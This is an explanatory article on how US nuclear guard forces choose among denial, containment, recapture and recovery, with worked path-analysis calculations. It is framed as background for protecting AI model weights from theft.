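# Denial versus containment and recapture: how guard forces protect nuclear material, and what this means for AI model weights

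## What do denial, containment, recapture and recovery mean?

Nuclear security means keeping bomb-usable material away from thieves and protecting nuclear plants from saboteurs. In the United States, two agencies oversee most of it. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the nuclear weapons plants and laboratories, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses power reactors and commercial fuel factories. Both require armed guards at the most dangerous sites. A guard force also needs to know the point by which it must have stopped an intruder, such as the fence, the vault door, or the outer gate on the way out. Planners call the main strategies denial, containment, recapture and recovery, and guards must do something different under each. Companies that hold the weights of AI models (the numbers that make up a trained model) now face a similar choice, since anyone who gets the weights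 can run the model.

### Detection, delay and response

The Department of Energy (DOE) calls its guards the protective force. DOE's *Safeguards and Security Glossary of Terms* (1995) defines the term to include security officers, security police officers and the couriers who move weapons and material between sites. *Safeguards and Security Program Planning and Management* (2005), a DOE manual for its sites, says the armed force exists "to deter and to defeat" attacks with major national security consequences. Under the manual, a site that is short of armed guards must not assign them to routine chores or to posts that exist only for managers' convenience.

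No site can post enough guards to watch everything, so the force depends on other measures to spot intruders (detection) and slow them down (delay). The guards provide the response.

The Department of Energy's *Manual for Physical Protection of Safeguards and Security Interests* (1997), a draft circulated for comment, lists intrusion sensors, tamper-indicating devices, surveillance of the material, measurements and bookkeeping as means of detection. Bookkeeping is included because some thieves are employees, who can carry material out a little at a time, which the department calls protracted theft. The accounts might reveal this kind of theft when a fence sensor would not. Wind and lightning can also set off sensors, so someone has to check the cause of an alarm before the guards commit to a response.

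Delay comes from walls, doors and bars, and from devices such as sticky foam, pop-up barriers and "cold smoke" that blinds intruders. The Department of Energy glossary gives a running speed of about 5 metres per second. At that speed an intruder crosses 100 metres of open ground in 20 seconds, so an alarm at the near edge gives the guards only 20 seconds. A door that takes minutes to cut through adds those minutes, but only if the alarm has already sounded, because undetected intruders can take as long as they need. Planners calculate these times for each path an intruder could take.

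Guards responding to an attack must get into position before the attackers finish, which planners call interruption, and then defeat them, which planners call neutralization. In DOE's glossary, to neutralize is to "render ineffective or stop the actions of an adversary", so attackers who surrender also count as neutralized.

### Special nuclear material and its categories

Special nuclear material is the legal name for plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235 (U-235). Some of it, such as ordinary low-enriched reactor fuel, can't be used in a bomb without further processing. US rules therefore grade special nuclear material from Category I, the most dangerous, down to Category IV.

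The classic Category I limits appear in the Department of Energy's *Physical Protection of Security Interests* (1985): 5,000 grams of U-235, counting only uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, or 2,000 grams of plutonium or uranium-233. For a mixture, the test is a weighted sum:

grams of U-235 + 2.5 × (grams of plutonium + grams of uranium-233) ≥ 5,000

The NRC uses the same sum for the sites it licenses and calls an amount that reaches 5,000 a "formula quantity". The factor of 2.5 converts one limit into the other, since 2,000 × 2.5 = 5,000.

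Suppose a store holds 3,000 grams of U-235 in highly enriched uranium and 900 grams of plutonium. Neither amount reaches its Category I limit alone, but together they give 3,000 + 2.5 × 900 = 5,250, so the store is Category I.

DOE's limits now also depend on the form of the material. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), an order that the department approved in August 2026, ranks material by "attractiveness", which is roughly how little work stands between a thief and a bomb. An assembled weapon is Category I whatever it weighs. For the rest, these are the lowest weights at which each category begins:

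| Form of material | Plutonium or uranium-233: Category I / II / III | U-235: Category I / II / III |
|---|---|---|
| Metal and other pure products | 2 / 0.4 / 0.2 kg | 5 / 1 / 0.4 kg |
| High-grade material, such as oxides and stronger solutions | 6 / 2 / 0.4 kg | 20 / 6 / 2 kg |
| Low-grade material, such as residues that need extensive reprocessing | none / 16 / 3 kg | none / 50 / 8 kg |

Category IV covers smaller amounts, as well as any amount of highly irradiated material or of uranium with less than 20 percent U-235. Under this table, the 900 grams of plutonium would be Category II as metal but only Category III as oxide.

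Two Category II lots in neighbouring rooms may add up to a Category I quantity if thieves combine them. DOE calls this roll-up. Under the 2026 order, a site must consider roll-up whenever the attackers it plans against could gather the material in one place and achieve their goal. A building with no single Category I item may therefore still need Category I protection.

The category largely determines how a site stores and guards its material. Under the Department of Energy's *Physical Protection* (2005), Category I material had to stay inside a "material access area" within a fenced and controlled "protected area", and complete weapons had to be kept in a vault. Category III material could be kept in a locked room or container in a less restricted zone, with either an alarm or a guard's check at least every eight hours.

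### The design basis threat

The design basis threat is the official description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat, including their numbers, equipment and tactics. Planners need to agree on this because a wall that stops two burglars with a crowbar may not stop a dozen soldiers with explosives. The Department of Energy (DOE), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Defense all use some version of it and keep the details secret. In its 2005 planning manual, DOE treated the description as a minimum, since local intelligence could justify planning against a worse threat.

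Under the 2026 order, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the branch of DOE that runs the weapons work, keeps the design basis threat as its baseline. Other branches now develop their own descriptions of the attackers from site-specific threat results, which a designated federal official must approve. Either way, the description is a planning standard, and a site that meets it may still lose to a larger or cleverer group.

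### One theft, five places to stop it

A hypothetical site has a fence, some open ground and a building with a vault inside. The vault holds a canister with enough plutonium metal to count as Category I. Four armed intruders want the canister, and they have left a truck outside the fence.

Under *denial*, the guards must stop the intruders before they control the canister or can use what is in it. The strict version, denial of access, requires the guards to stop the intruders before they reach the canister, so the fight takes place in the yard or the corridor. Denial of task is looser and allows the intruders to reach the canister, as long as the guards stop them before they finish what they came to do.

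Under *containment*, the guards have not yet failed if the intruders get hold of the canister. The guards fail when it crosses a set boundary, such as the building wall or the fence, so their job is to block every way out.

*Recapture* begins with the intruders shut inside the building with the canister of plutonium. The boundary is holding, but the guards have to go in and take the canister from them. Containment gives the guards time to prepare for that, but doesn't by itself get the canister back. The barriers that slowed the intruders may now slow the guards too, and in 2005 the Department of Energy told its sites to allow for re-entry in all their barrier plans.

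*Recovery* starts once the truck has driven away with the canister. It means finding the material and taking it back. Guards posted around a vault are not much use for this, because the hard part may be the search.

*Pursuit* means chasing the suspects. The Department of Energy (DOE) puts it last in its list, although it starts before most recoveries do. If the guards keep the truck in sight, nobody has to search for it. A chase soon leaves the site, and DOE now requires each site to have "fresh pursuit" procedures for following suspects across jurisdictional lines.

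This order comes from the Department of Energy's 1997 draft, in which strategies "may range from denial, to containment, to recapture/recovery and/or pursuit". The companion document for the companies that run the sites, the department's *CRD for Physical Protection of Safeguards and Security* (1997), uses the same order. Under both drafts, denial applies where unauthorized access would create an unacceptable risk of Category I theft. Containment applies to the removal of Category II or greater material that could roll up to Category I. If either fails, recapture, recovery or pursuit must follow, and the drafts call for forces that can react quickly.

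Those were drafts, but the manual that the Department of Energy (DOE) issued in 2005 required sites with weapons or with Category I or II material to address denial and containment "as well as recapture, recovery, and/or pursuit". The planning manual of the same year referred sites to the design basis threat to choose among them. The 2026 order has each site develop its own protection strategies and record them in a security plan that a federal official approves. The terms have been fairly stable, but DOE has changed which documents settle who must do what.

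The strategies also require different people. Under the Department of Energy's (DOE) 2005 scheme, one grade of security police officer carried out denial and containment, while a separate Special Response Team handled recapture, recovery and pursuit. DOE wanted the team's recapture element to have enough extra resources to remain capable if denial failed. This makes sense because guards who had just been defeated defending a vault would be in no position to lead the assault to retake it.

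"Recapture" and "recovery" cause more confusion than the other terms. DOE's manuals often combine them as "recapture/recovery", but its glossary defines them separately. It defines recapture as regaining custody of a weapon or material from unauthorized people, without specifying where the weapon or material is. Recovery means locating it "if necessary" and regaining control after somebody has removed it from DOE's custody. Regaining a canister from a hijacked truck could therefore fall under both. The glossary also defines "recovery operations" as actions to regain control of a situation. In the NRC's emergency-planning rules, "recovery" refers to putting things back in order after a reactor accident. It is simplest to distinguish the two terms by place, using "recapture" for regaining material on the site and "recovery" for regaining it after it has left.

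### Theft and sabotage

The canister example assumes that the intruders want to take something away. A theft is complete when the material leaves, whereas saboteurs can finish at the target and may not plan to leave at all. The Department of Energy defines radiological sabotage by its result, a deliberately caused radiological incident with an unacceptable impact on the health and safety of workers, the public or the environment. Once that has happened, there is no stolen material to pursue or recover.

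For sabotage targets, the Department of Energy's 1997 draft lists denial, then containment, then "consequence mitigation", which replaces recapture, recovery and pursuit. Mitigation means limiting the harm. Examples in the department's 2005 manual include equipment that shuts down automatically, backup systems, shelters, and keeping smaller stocks of dangerous material.

It is less clear how containment helps against sabotage. Guards might help by keeping saboteurs in one building from reaching a second, but holding the exits would not help if a saboteur were already beside the target with explosives.

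Some attacks belong to both kinds. Intruders who reach a vault full of plutonium might try to build a crude nuclear device on the spot. They would need the same material as a thief but would not have to carry it past the gate, so a guard force that had planned only to catch them on the way out would be in the wrong place. The 1997 draft puts this case under denial, together with the theft of Category I material.

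## How do planners work out whether guards can arrive in time?

Guards who arrive after the intruders have left can neither deny them the material nor contain them, so before a site commits to a strategy, its planners estimate how long an attack would continue after the first alarm and how long the guards would need to get into position. *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) calls this "fundamentally a race". The calculation is mostly addition and multiplication, but finding reliable numbers to use in it is harder.

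### The attackers' time and the guards' time

Planners start by writing down an adversary path, an ordered list of actions that ends in theft or sabotage if every action succeeds. Sandia National Laboratories, the DOE laboratory that developed much of the method, gives an example in its course material *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007). Saboteurs get through a fence, an outer door, a wall and an inner door, and then destroy a pump.

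Each action the attackers take uses up time, and some may set off a detector. Task time is how long the attackers still need to finish from a given point on their path. Response time runs from the first alarm until enough guards are in position to stop them, and travel may account for less than half of it. At a hypothetical site, the response might take 200 seconds: 30 for an operator to check a camera, 10 to radio the guards, 50 for the guards to collect their weapons, 80 to drive over and 30 to take up positions.

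Planners also give each detector a probability of detection (PD), which is the chance that the sensor registers the intruder, the signal reaches the control room, and the operator decides that the alarm is real. If the probabilities of these steps are 0.95, 0.98 and 0.97, PD is their product, about 0.90. A perfect sensor would raise it only to 0.95.

### The critical detection point

Planners need to assess timely detection, meaning detection while the guards can still get there. Checking that the total delay on a path exceeds the response time isn't enough, because delay counts only once the alarm has sounded. The chance of detecting the attackers anywhere on the path is also misleading, because it includes alarms that come too late, such as one in the last ten seconds.

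To find out which detectors are timely, planners work backwards from the end of the path, adding up task times until the total exceeds the response time. This gives them the critical detection point, the last point at which detection still leaves more task time than response time. They then count every detector up to that point and ignore the rest. The probability of interruption (PI) is the chance that at least one of the counted detectors works:

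PI = 1 − (1 − PD₁) × (1 − PD₂) × … × (1 − PDₖ)

Here k is the last detector at or before the critical detection point. Each bracket is the chance that one detector misses the attackers, so the product is the chance that all the detectors miss them.

In the pump example, the attackers need 6 seconds for the fence, 84 for the outer door, 120 for the wall, 84 for the inner door and 20 for the pump. The guards need 120 seconds to arrive, and each detector goes off as the attackers finish a step. Once the attackers are through the outer door, they still have 224 seconds of work left, so the guards can arrive in time. Once they are through the wall, they have only 104 seconds left, and the guards would arrive too late. PI therefore depends only on the detectors at the fence and the outer door, which have PDs of 0.1 and 0.6, so PI is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64. The inner door's detector has a PD of 0.9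 but doesn't raise PI, because it goes off too late for the guards to respond.

The course then makes three improvements to the site. It cuts the guards' response time by 80 seconds, to 40 seconds, adds 30 seconds of delay at the pump and raises the outer door's PD to 0.9. Together, these changes bring PI to 0.9973. The course notes that the site probably doesn't need all three, and the arithmetic supports this. The better door sensor alone gives a PI of 0.91. Cutting 80 seconds from the response or adding 30 seconds of delay gives 0.892 on its own, because either change makes the wall's detector timely.

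### One site, three finish lines

Planners can use the same method to see what happens when a site changes its strategy. In this invented example, thieves must cross a fence and a yard, break through a door and a vault wall, pack the material and leave. Detectors at the fence, door and vault go off as soon as the thieves start on each barrier. The last three columns give the task time remaining at the start of each step.

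| Step | PD | Time for the step | Left until they enter the vault | Left until they finish packing | Left until they leave the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.9 | 10 s | 220 s | 280 s | 360 s |
| Yard | none | 30 s | 210 s | 270 s | 350 s |
| Door | 0.8 | 60 s | 180 s | 240 s | 320 s |
| Vault | 0.9 | 120 s | 120 s | 180 s | 260 s |
| Packing | none | 60 s | – | 60 s | 140 s |
| Exit | none | 80 s | – | – | 80 s |

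Suppose the guards need 200 seconds to arrive. Under denial of access, an alarm at the fence gives them 220 seconds before the attackers enter the vault, but an alarm at the door gives them only 180. Only an alarm at the fence gives the guards enough time, so the probability of interruption (PI) is 0.90.

Under denial of task, the line is the end of packing. The door alarm now leaves 240 seconds, so it counts as well, and PI rises to 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. Under containment, the line is the site boundary. Even the vault alarm then leaves enough time, so PI is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.998.

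If the operator needs 30 seconds longer to check the camera, the response takes 230 seconds. PI for denial of access then falls from 0.90 to 0, because even an immediate alarm at the fence leaves the guards only 220 seconds. The other two figures do not change.

The choice of strategy changes the guards' deadline for stopping the attackers, even though the site, detectors and attackers stay the same. A later deadline gives the guards more time and makes more of the detectors useful. How much it helps depends on how long the attackers take to pack and leave, and someone copying a file may need very little time.

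But a higher PI doesn't make containment the safer strategy. In a hypothetical attack, the fence and door detectors both fail, the vault alarm sounds at 100 seconds, and the guards are in position at 300 seconds. By then the attackers, who entered the vault 80 seconds earlier, have packed the material and are on their way out with it. Under containment this still counts as an interruption. The formula leaves out what the attackers could do with the material in the meantime, which determines whether a site can tolerate such an interruption.

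The figures also assume that the detectors fail independently. If a single fault, such as a dead alarm console, caused every miss at the fence and also blocked the other detectors' alarms, PI with a 200-second response would be 0.90 under all three strategies, so the later finish lines would offer no advantage.

### Arriving and winning

PI covers only whether the guards arrive in time. The probability of neutralization (PN) is the chance that they then defeat the attackers, which depends partly on how many guards arrive and how well armed they are. System effectiveness (PE) combines the two:

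PE = PI × PN

If PN were 0.9 at the invented site, PE with a 200-second response would be 0.81 for denial of access, 0.88 for denial of task and 0.90 for containment. Once PI is close to 1, better sensors hardly raise PE, because it is limited by the guards' chance of winning the fight (PN).

PN is unlikely to be the same for all three, since guards who meet the attackers in the yard face a different fight from those who block the gate. PI and PN therefore need to describe the same attack. The Sandia course teaches students to multiply a path's PI by a PN from a crude model based only on numbers, weapons and arrival times, but it describes this method as "now-discredited" and uses it only to save classroom time. Working analysts in the United States expand the path into a full scenario that includes each attacker's movements and equipment, then estimate PE from computer simulations and mock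 battles. PE = PI × PN is still a good way to see where a defence could fail, but a PE calculated from two rough estimates is not very reliable.

### EASI, for times that vary

The times so far have been single numbers, but real times vary. Guards may be at the far end of the site when the alarm sounds, and attackers may drop a tool. In the 1970s, Sandia developed a method called EASI (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption) that allows for this variation. *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) describes a pocket calculator version that could handle a path of up to 25 tasks.

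EASI gives each task time, and the response time, a mean and a standard deviation, and assumes that they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). It then considers each detector as the possible source of the first alarm. Interruption at detector i requires that all earlier detectors miss, that detector i works, that the message reaches the guards, and that the attackers then need longer than the guards do. Adding up these chances over all n detectors gives PI:

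PI = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ (1 − PD₁) × … × (1 − PDᵢ₋₁) × PDᵢ × PC × P(Tᵢ > R)

PC is the probability that the message gets through, Tᵢ is the task time left at detector i, and R is the response time. To find the last term, planners calculate

z = (mean of Tᵢ − mean of R) ÷ √(variance of Tᵢ + variance of R)

and look up the share of a bell curve that lies below z. Bennett and Sasser's calculator program used a close substitute, e^(1.7z) ÷ (1 + e^(1.7z)). Their version also differs from the formula above, which follows Rivera and colleagues, in letting a later detector raise the alarm if an earlier message fails to get through. This makes PI slightly higher.

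In one example, a saboteur crosses open ground in view of a television camera and then breaks through two alarmed doors. With an average response time of four minutes, the probability of interruption (PI) is 0.35. Raising the camera's probability of detection (PD) from 0.3 to 0.8 increases PI to 0.75. Keeping the old camera but halving the response time increases PI to 0.91, because guards responding to the outer door's alarm can then arrive in time.

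Suppose that at the invented site with three finish lines, each task time has a standard deviation of 30 percent of its mean, the response time has a standard deviation of 60 seconds, and every message gets through. After an alarm at the fence, the attackers need an average of 220 more seconds to reach the vault, and the guards need an average of 200 seconds to respond. The fixed-time method treats that 20-second margin as certain success. EASI gives z = 0.27, or about a 61 percent chance that the guards arrive in time.

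| Attackers must not… | Fixed times, 200 s response | Fixed times, 230 s response | EASI, 200 s average response | EASI, 230 s average response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enter the vault | 0.90 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| finish packing | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| leave the site | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

EASI removes the sudden drop from 0.90 to 0, which came from treating a 20-second margin as safe and a 10-second shortfall as hopeless. The guards' chances of arriving in time are close to even in both cases. The extra 30 seconds also hurts every strategy, including the two that seemed unaffected. The ranking stays the same, but denial of access looks much weaker than its 0.90 suggested.

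Part of this gap comes from using an average response time in the fixed-time method. Sandia's course advises planners to use a time that the guards can reliably meet. With a time that the guards would beat nine times in ten, about 277 seconds here, the fixed-time method would give 0 for denial of access, 0.90 for denial of task and 0.98 for containment. The results for denial of task and containment are close to EASI's.

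EASI models times with a bell curve, which has no lower limit, so it gives a small probability to impossible times, such as cutting through a door in less than zero seconds. And because the times vary, the critical detection point is no longer fixed, since the last detector that leaves guards enough time to respond may differ from one attack to the next.

### Where the delay figures come from

Planners need measurements of how long tasks such as breaking through a door take. Rivera and colleagues report that budgets often limit testers to six or fewer repetitions of a task, and that many tasks get only one, two or three. Test crews also learn with practice, so their later attempts tend to be faster than a real attacker's single attempt.

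Planners usually respond to poor data by being pessimistic. They assume a fast time for each of the intruders' tasks, a slow one for the guards and a low PD for each detector. Each choice may be reasonable, but the pessimism builds up along the path. At the invented site, a planner who assumed that every task went one standard deviation faster than average would cut the time from the fence to the vault from 220 seconds to 154. A single task has about a 16 percent chance of going at least one standard deviation faster than average. The four tasks together have only about a 5 percent chance of taking 154 seconds or less, because slow tasks usually offset some of the fast ones.

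This problem is worse for longer attacks, and the result can even depend on how many steps the analyst divides the attack into. Rivera and colleagues give the example of blasting through a wall, where a cautious estimate for the whole job may be much longer than the sum of cautious estimates for placing the charge, retreating, detonating it, waiting for the dust to settle, returning and clearing the hole.

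For a path with seven barriers and 28 tasks, the traditional calculation adds up the average task times from real test data, which gave 3,227 seconds. A common rule of thumb takes half the average for highly capable attackers and one and a half times the average for weak ones, which gave a range of 1,614 to 4,841 seconds. An alternative is a Bayesian model, which combines test results with prior estimates and tracks the remaining uncertainty. Its median was similar, at 3,453 seconds, but its central 95 percent range was 2,295 to 14,311 seconds.

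So the traditional worst case was 11 minutes faster than a time that, according to the model, attackers would beat only once in 40 attempts. A site that planned for 1,614 seconds might well be paying for guards it doesn't need. The researchers argue that traditional figures lead to excessive spending.

Planners can't treat 2,295 seconds as a safe minimum, because the old test records rarely state how skilled the crews were. If they were mediocre, an expert team could be faster than anything in the range. The upper end, almost four hours, probably reflects the shortage of data more than a real chance of such a slow attack. The statistical method is still the better of the two, because it shows planners how uncertain their estimates are. *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory training module, warns that calculated results "can falsely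 imply greater accuracy than available data supports". It teaches experts to rate each step from "very low" to "very high" instead.

### Searching every path

PI for one path is of limited use if the attackers can take another. Suppose the building at the invented site also has a loading door that takes 10 seconds to break through instead of 60, with the same PD of 0.8. Even the fence alarm would then come 170 seconds before the attackers enter the vault. That is too late for a 200-second response, so PI for denial of access falls from 0.90 to 0. For denial of task, PI falls from 0.98 to 0.90 because the door alarm now comes too late. For containment, it stays at 0.998.

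Planners usually score the whole site by the PI of the path where it is lowest. Lecture notes from Sandia National Laboratories (2015) say this conservatively assumes that the attackers can identify that path.

Analysts list the possible paths by drawing an adversary sequence diagram, which shows the site as a series of areas with every door, wall and gate between them. *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model* (Rodriguez, 2007) gives the example of a small facility with two ways through the outer boundary, three into the protected area, three into the building and two through each of the next two layers, which makes 72 ways in. Thieves can leave by a different route, so there are 72 × 72 = 5,184 complete paths, before counting the choice between force, stealth and deceit at each barrier. Denial, which means stopping thieves before they remove the material from its place, is harder for the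 guards but simpler to analyse, because the analyst needs only the 72 entry paths.

Software can search all these paths for the lowest PI, but the standard search programs use one fixed value for each time and detector. A Monte Carlo simulation instead runs the attack many thousands of times, drawing new values, and often a new route, on each run. This can represent a site in much more detail. However, Rivera and colleagues point out that a program that chooses routes at random can't guarantee it has found the attackers' best one. Analysts therefore often use a path search to find the weak routes and then simulate those closely.

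In *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, a 2023 Monte Carlo study, Ozkutuk and Chirayath tested how much the attackers' approach matters. They modelled a fictional research institute with a 700-second response time and ran 100,000 simulations for each combination of attacker strategy and insider help. Some attackers chose their route at random. Others rushed and ignored the detectors, moved stealthily and ignored the delays, or combined rushing with stealth. The best-informed attackers knew the layout and the critical detection point and took the most vulnerable path. The program recalculated the critical detection point for each path, whereas a single-path analysis keeps it fixed.

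| Help from an insider | Random route | Most vulnerable path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Removes detection | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Removes delay | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Removes both | 0.79 | 0.73 |

These are average PIs, and individual runs typically varied by 0.06 to 0.09 either way. The other three strategies had PIs between the two columns or equal to the random route's. The choice of a normal, Poisson or uniform distribution for the PDs made little difference. Spending did not reliably predict PI. About $28,000 worth of detectors could produce a PI of 0.98 or 0.6, depending on which ones the designer chose.

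Full knowledge of the site gained the attackers surprisingly little, only 0.03. This may be because the fictional institute's routes are all about equally hard, which leaves attackers little to exploit. The loading door above shows how different an unbalanced site can be. An average over random routes also measures something different from the usual site score, which assumes a well-informed enemy. The study is more persuasive on insiders, where losing a delay weakened the defence more than losing a detector in every column. This is probably because other detectors can cover for a missing one, whereas lost seconds can make several detections too late at once.

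Planners still need judgement when they use more realistic software. An expert panel that advised Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) concluded in ONR's *Security modelling and simulation software to support risk decision-making* (2024) that such tools can help test emergency plans, but that their value depends on the users' competence and the integrity of the software and data.

### Attackers who adapt

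Rivera and colleagues describe an attacker's best plan as staying undetected up to the critical detection point and then moving as fast as possible, since guards alerted after that can't arrive in time.

Suppose stealth cuts the PD at the invented site's fence from 0.9 to 0.3. With fixed times and a 200-second response, PI for denial of access falls to 0.30, because the fence was the only timely detector. PI falls to 0.86 for denial of task and 0.986 for containment. Attackers could also create a diversion to delay the guards. An extra 30 seconds would reduce PI for denial of access to 0, even if every sensor worked normally. A site that chooses a strict goal such as denial of access therefore needs several good detectors far from the target, so that defeating one isn't enough.

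A path calculation assumes that the attackers follow a fixed plan. Real attackers might change their route when they hear an alarm, and guards might guess wrong about where the attackers are going. According to Sandia's 2015 notes, the developers of the early tools knew this problem was important and hard but did not know how to solve it, so they used simple rules of the form "if alarm X do Y". This is one reason sites also run exercises in which people play both the attackers and the guards.

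### Insiders who start past the detectors

An employee with permission to enter the building passes the fence and the door without raising an alarm, so at the invented site this person starts at the vault. With a 200-second response, the vault alarm comes too late for denial of access or denial of task, and PI is 0 for both. PI for containment is still 0.90. But if the employee can also open the vault normally, only packing and exit remain. These take 140 seconds, so PI is 0 for containment too, even if a detector in the vault is certain to work. The site would need to detect the theft earlier or slow down the exit, for example with a portal that stays locked until a guard has checked whoever is leaving.

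The Oak Ridge module assumes that a nonviolent insider will stop when confronted, so analysts usually rate only detection and assessment (recognizing what an alarm means) and leave out the guards' arrival and the fight. In its example, a worker takes material from a storeroom during a break and hides it on the way to another building. The experts rate the site's defences "low". They recommend requiring two people for any work in the storeroom, installing a gate that opens only for two badges, and having a separate team carry the samples. These changes raise the rating to "very high" without adding guards.

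An insider can also help a group from outside. Sandia's course accounts for this by lowering the detection probabilities and delay times that the insider could affect, and by lengthening the response time. The result then depends on planners' judgment of what an employee could do.

### Is the attack over when the task is complete?

Path analysis treats the defence as beaten once the attackers complete their task. Yadav, Christian and colleagues (2022) argue in *Risk-informed Physical Security Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants* that this may be too early for a reactor. After saboteurs wreck the cooling equipment, the core takes time to overheat, and the operators may be able to save it with portable pumps and generators. How much this equipment helped varied across the four attacks they simulated. Including it in the analysis cut the chance of core damage from 33 percent to 4 percent in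 one attack, but only from 18 percent to 13 percent in another.

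## Why must theft of bomb-usable material be prevented outright?

Operators may still be able to save a reactor's core after sabotage, but once Category I material, the most dangerous grade, is stolen from a site, there may be no later chance to prevent harm. The Department of Energy (DOE) has therefore long expected its guards to stop such a theft before the material leaves the site. It has been less consistent about requiring denial, a stricter standard under which guards must stop attackers before they control the material or can use it.

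### Attackers who don't need to leave

Category I starts at 2 kg of plutonium metal, which has a volume of about 100 cubic centimetres, less than a third of a soft-drink can. While the plutonium is in a vault, the guards know where it is and have walls and alarms to help protect it. After a successful theft, they lose these advantages, and the thieves can hide the plutonium and spend weeks building a weapon. DOE's *Manual for Protection and Control of Safeguards and Security Interests* (1994) describes the possible consequences of terrorists using a weapon of mass destruction as "so grave as to demand the highest reasonably attainable standard of security".

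The argument for denial is that holding the exits could keep the material from leaving a site but would not stop attackers who plan to use it there. Under the 1994 manual, sites had to prevent "unauthorized control" of the most sensitive material. DOE defined this as an opportunity to set off a nuclear detonation or scatter radioactive material, to credibly threaten either one, or to assemble an improvised nuclear device on the site, meaning a crude bomb made from whatever material the attackers find.

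The definition includes threats, so attackers could do serious harm without building a bomb. A group that held a vault of plutonium could make demands, and officials would have to guess whether it had a working device. The guards would also have to judge whether an assault might set off the explosion they were trying to prevent.

According to *Nuclear Security* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, DOE's 2003 planning assumptions described terrorists who were willing to commit suicide and could attack without warning. DOE officials also expected any attack to be short and violent, and over before outside help could arrive.

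At the hypothetical site in the last section, containment gave the guards an extra 140 seconds, the time thieves needed to pack the plutonium and get out. Attackers who plan to use the plutonium where it is can skip both steps. If they only need control of the vault, the chance that a 200-second response comes too late rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 10. Guards posted at the exits would also have to fight their way back in.

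The strength of this argument depends on whether attackers could produce a nuclear explosion with the material in a particular building. That risk is different for an assembled weapon than for plutonium dissolved in a tank. DOE restricts information about the subject, which has left some security managers unable to choose sensibly between denial and containment. GAO found that some sites run by DOE's Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up former weapons plants, had no information at all about whether attackers could improvise a nuclear device there.

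### Which material needed denial?

DOE's *Physical Protection of Special Nuclear Material and Vital Equipment* (1988) had each site record its "exclusion, containment, and neutralization strategies". Exclusion, or keeping attackers out, is close to what DOE later called denial.

The 1994 DOE manual required denial wherever unauthorized access posed an unacceptable risk. Its examples were certain sabotage targets and "Category IA" material, which seems to mean Category I material at attractiveness level A. DOE's current table uses that level only for assembled weapons and test devices. The manual prescribed containment to prevent the removal of anything in Category II or above. Plutonium metal that a thief could recast into a bomb core might therefore have been protected only by containment, unless somebody judged that access to it was itself an unacceptable risk.

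The 1997 drafts would have extended denial to the theft of Category I material in general. DOE took a bigger step after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In a classified directive issued on October 3, the Secretary of Energy told all sites to plan and carry out a move to denial and called for more tests of the guards at the most critical facilities.

The sites never finished carrying out the directive. GAO blamed the expected cost and confusion over what the directive meant. DOE's guidance on denial had varied over the years, so sites interpreted it differently. Some sites run by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), DOE's weapons branch, already planned to keep attackers away from the material, while others planned to interrupt attackers who had reached it. Most of the cleanup sites relied on containment, with recapture as a backup.

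Some sites without a denial strategy estimated that a complete switch to the strictest version would cost between about $30 million and $200 million. A security official at one NNSA site calculated that the directive would require as many as 30 full-scale mock battles a year. Most sites did not carry out the extra tests, because their guards were already working long overtime shifts under other emergency measures.

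### The 2003 compromise

In May 2003 DOE replaced the directive with a new design basis threat. Besides describing the attackers, this version told sites which strategy to use, and it based the choice on what the attackers were likely to want:

| Attackers' likely aim | Required strategy |
|---|---|
| Steal a nuclear weapon or test device | Denial of task |
| Steal nuclear material | Containment with recapture |
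| Build an improvised nuclear device on the site | Denial of access or denial of task |

For an ordinary theft of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, DOE required guards to keep the thieves from escaping and to retake the material as soon as possible, but it did not require denial. This makes sense if the thieves would need time and a workshop elsewhere to make a bomb. If they could make one in the building, the site had to switch to denial.

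A special team of weapons designers and security specialists assessed each site's potential for improvised nuclear devices. The team briefed senior officials in March 2004, ten months after the new policy took effect. When GAO reported the next month, the Secretary had not yet announced which sites raised this concern. The decision mattered most for the cleanup sites, because nobody had assessed their potential before and their formal strategy was still containment.

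DOE officials also disagreed about how many attackers to plan for. Sites with complete weapons had to be able to defeat a much larger group than other Category I sites, even those where attackers might be able to build a nuclear device. DOE's Office of Security cited expert opinion to defend the difference, and the policy was based on the view that terrorists would find a finished weapon more attractive. DOE's independent inspectors objected that the worst outcome at both kinds of site was a nuclear detonation, so both should meet the same standard.

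The inspectors had the better argument on consequences, but the likelihood of an attack also matters, and a finished weapon saves a terrorist a great deal of work. The influence of money weakens the Office of Security's position. Officials at all levels told GAO that concern over resources played a large part in the 2003 policy. Some called it the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford to defend against.

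A site could avoid the expense by moving its material. One cleanup site planned to meet the new policy by closing two facilities, consolidating the remaining material in fewer buildings and sending its Category I material to another site. A site with no Category I material needs neither strategy for protecting it, but the site that receives the shipment has more to protect.

### What the secret orders decide

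DOE revised its design basis threat order again in November 2005, then replaced it in August 2008 with the *Graded Security Protection (GSP) Policy*. The policy was classified Secret, and the public version is a cover page with a contact name for anyone entitled to a copy. In 2016 DOE returned to the old name with a new Design Basis Threat order, DOE O 470.3C.

These orders fill gaps in the rules that DOE does publish. DOE's *Physical Protection Program* (DOE O 473.1A, 2021) required protection measures for the most dangerous assets to address "denial or containment", as well as recapture, recovery or pursuit by armed guards. Readers outside the government could see that a site needed either denial or containment, but not which. The choice depended partly on the asset's protection level, which DOE defined in the 2016 order.

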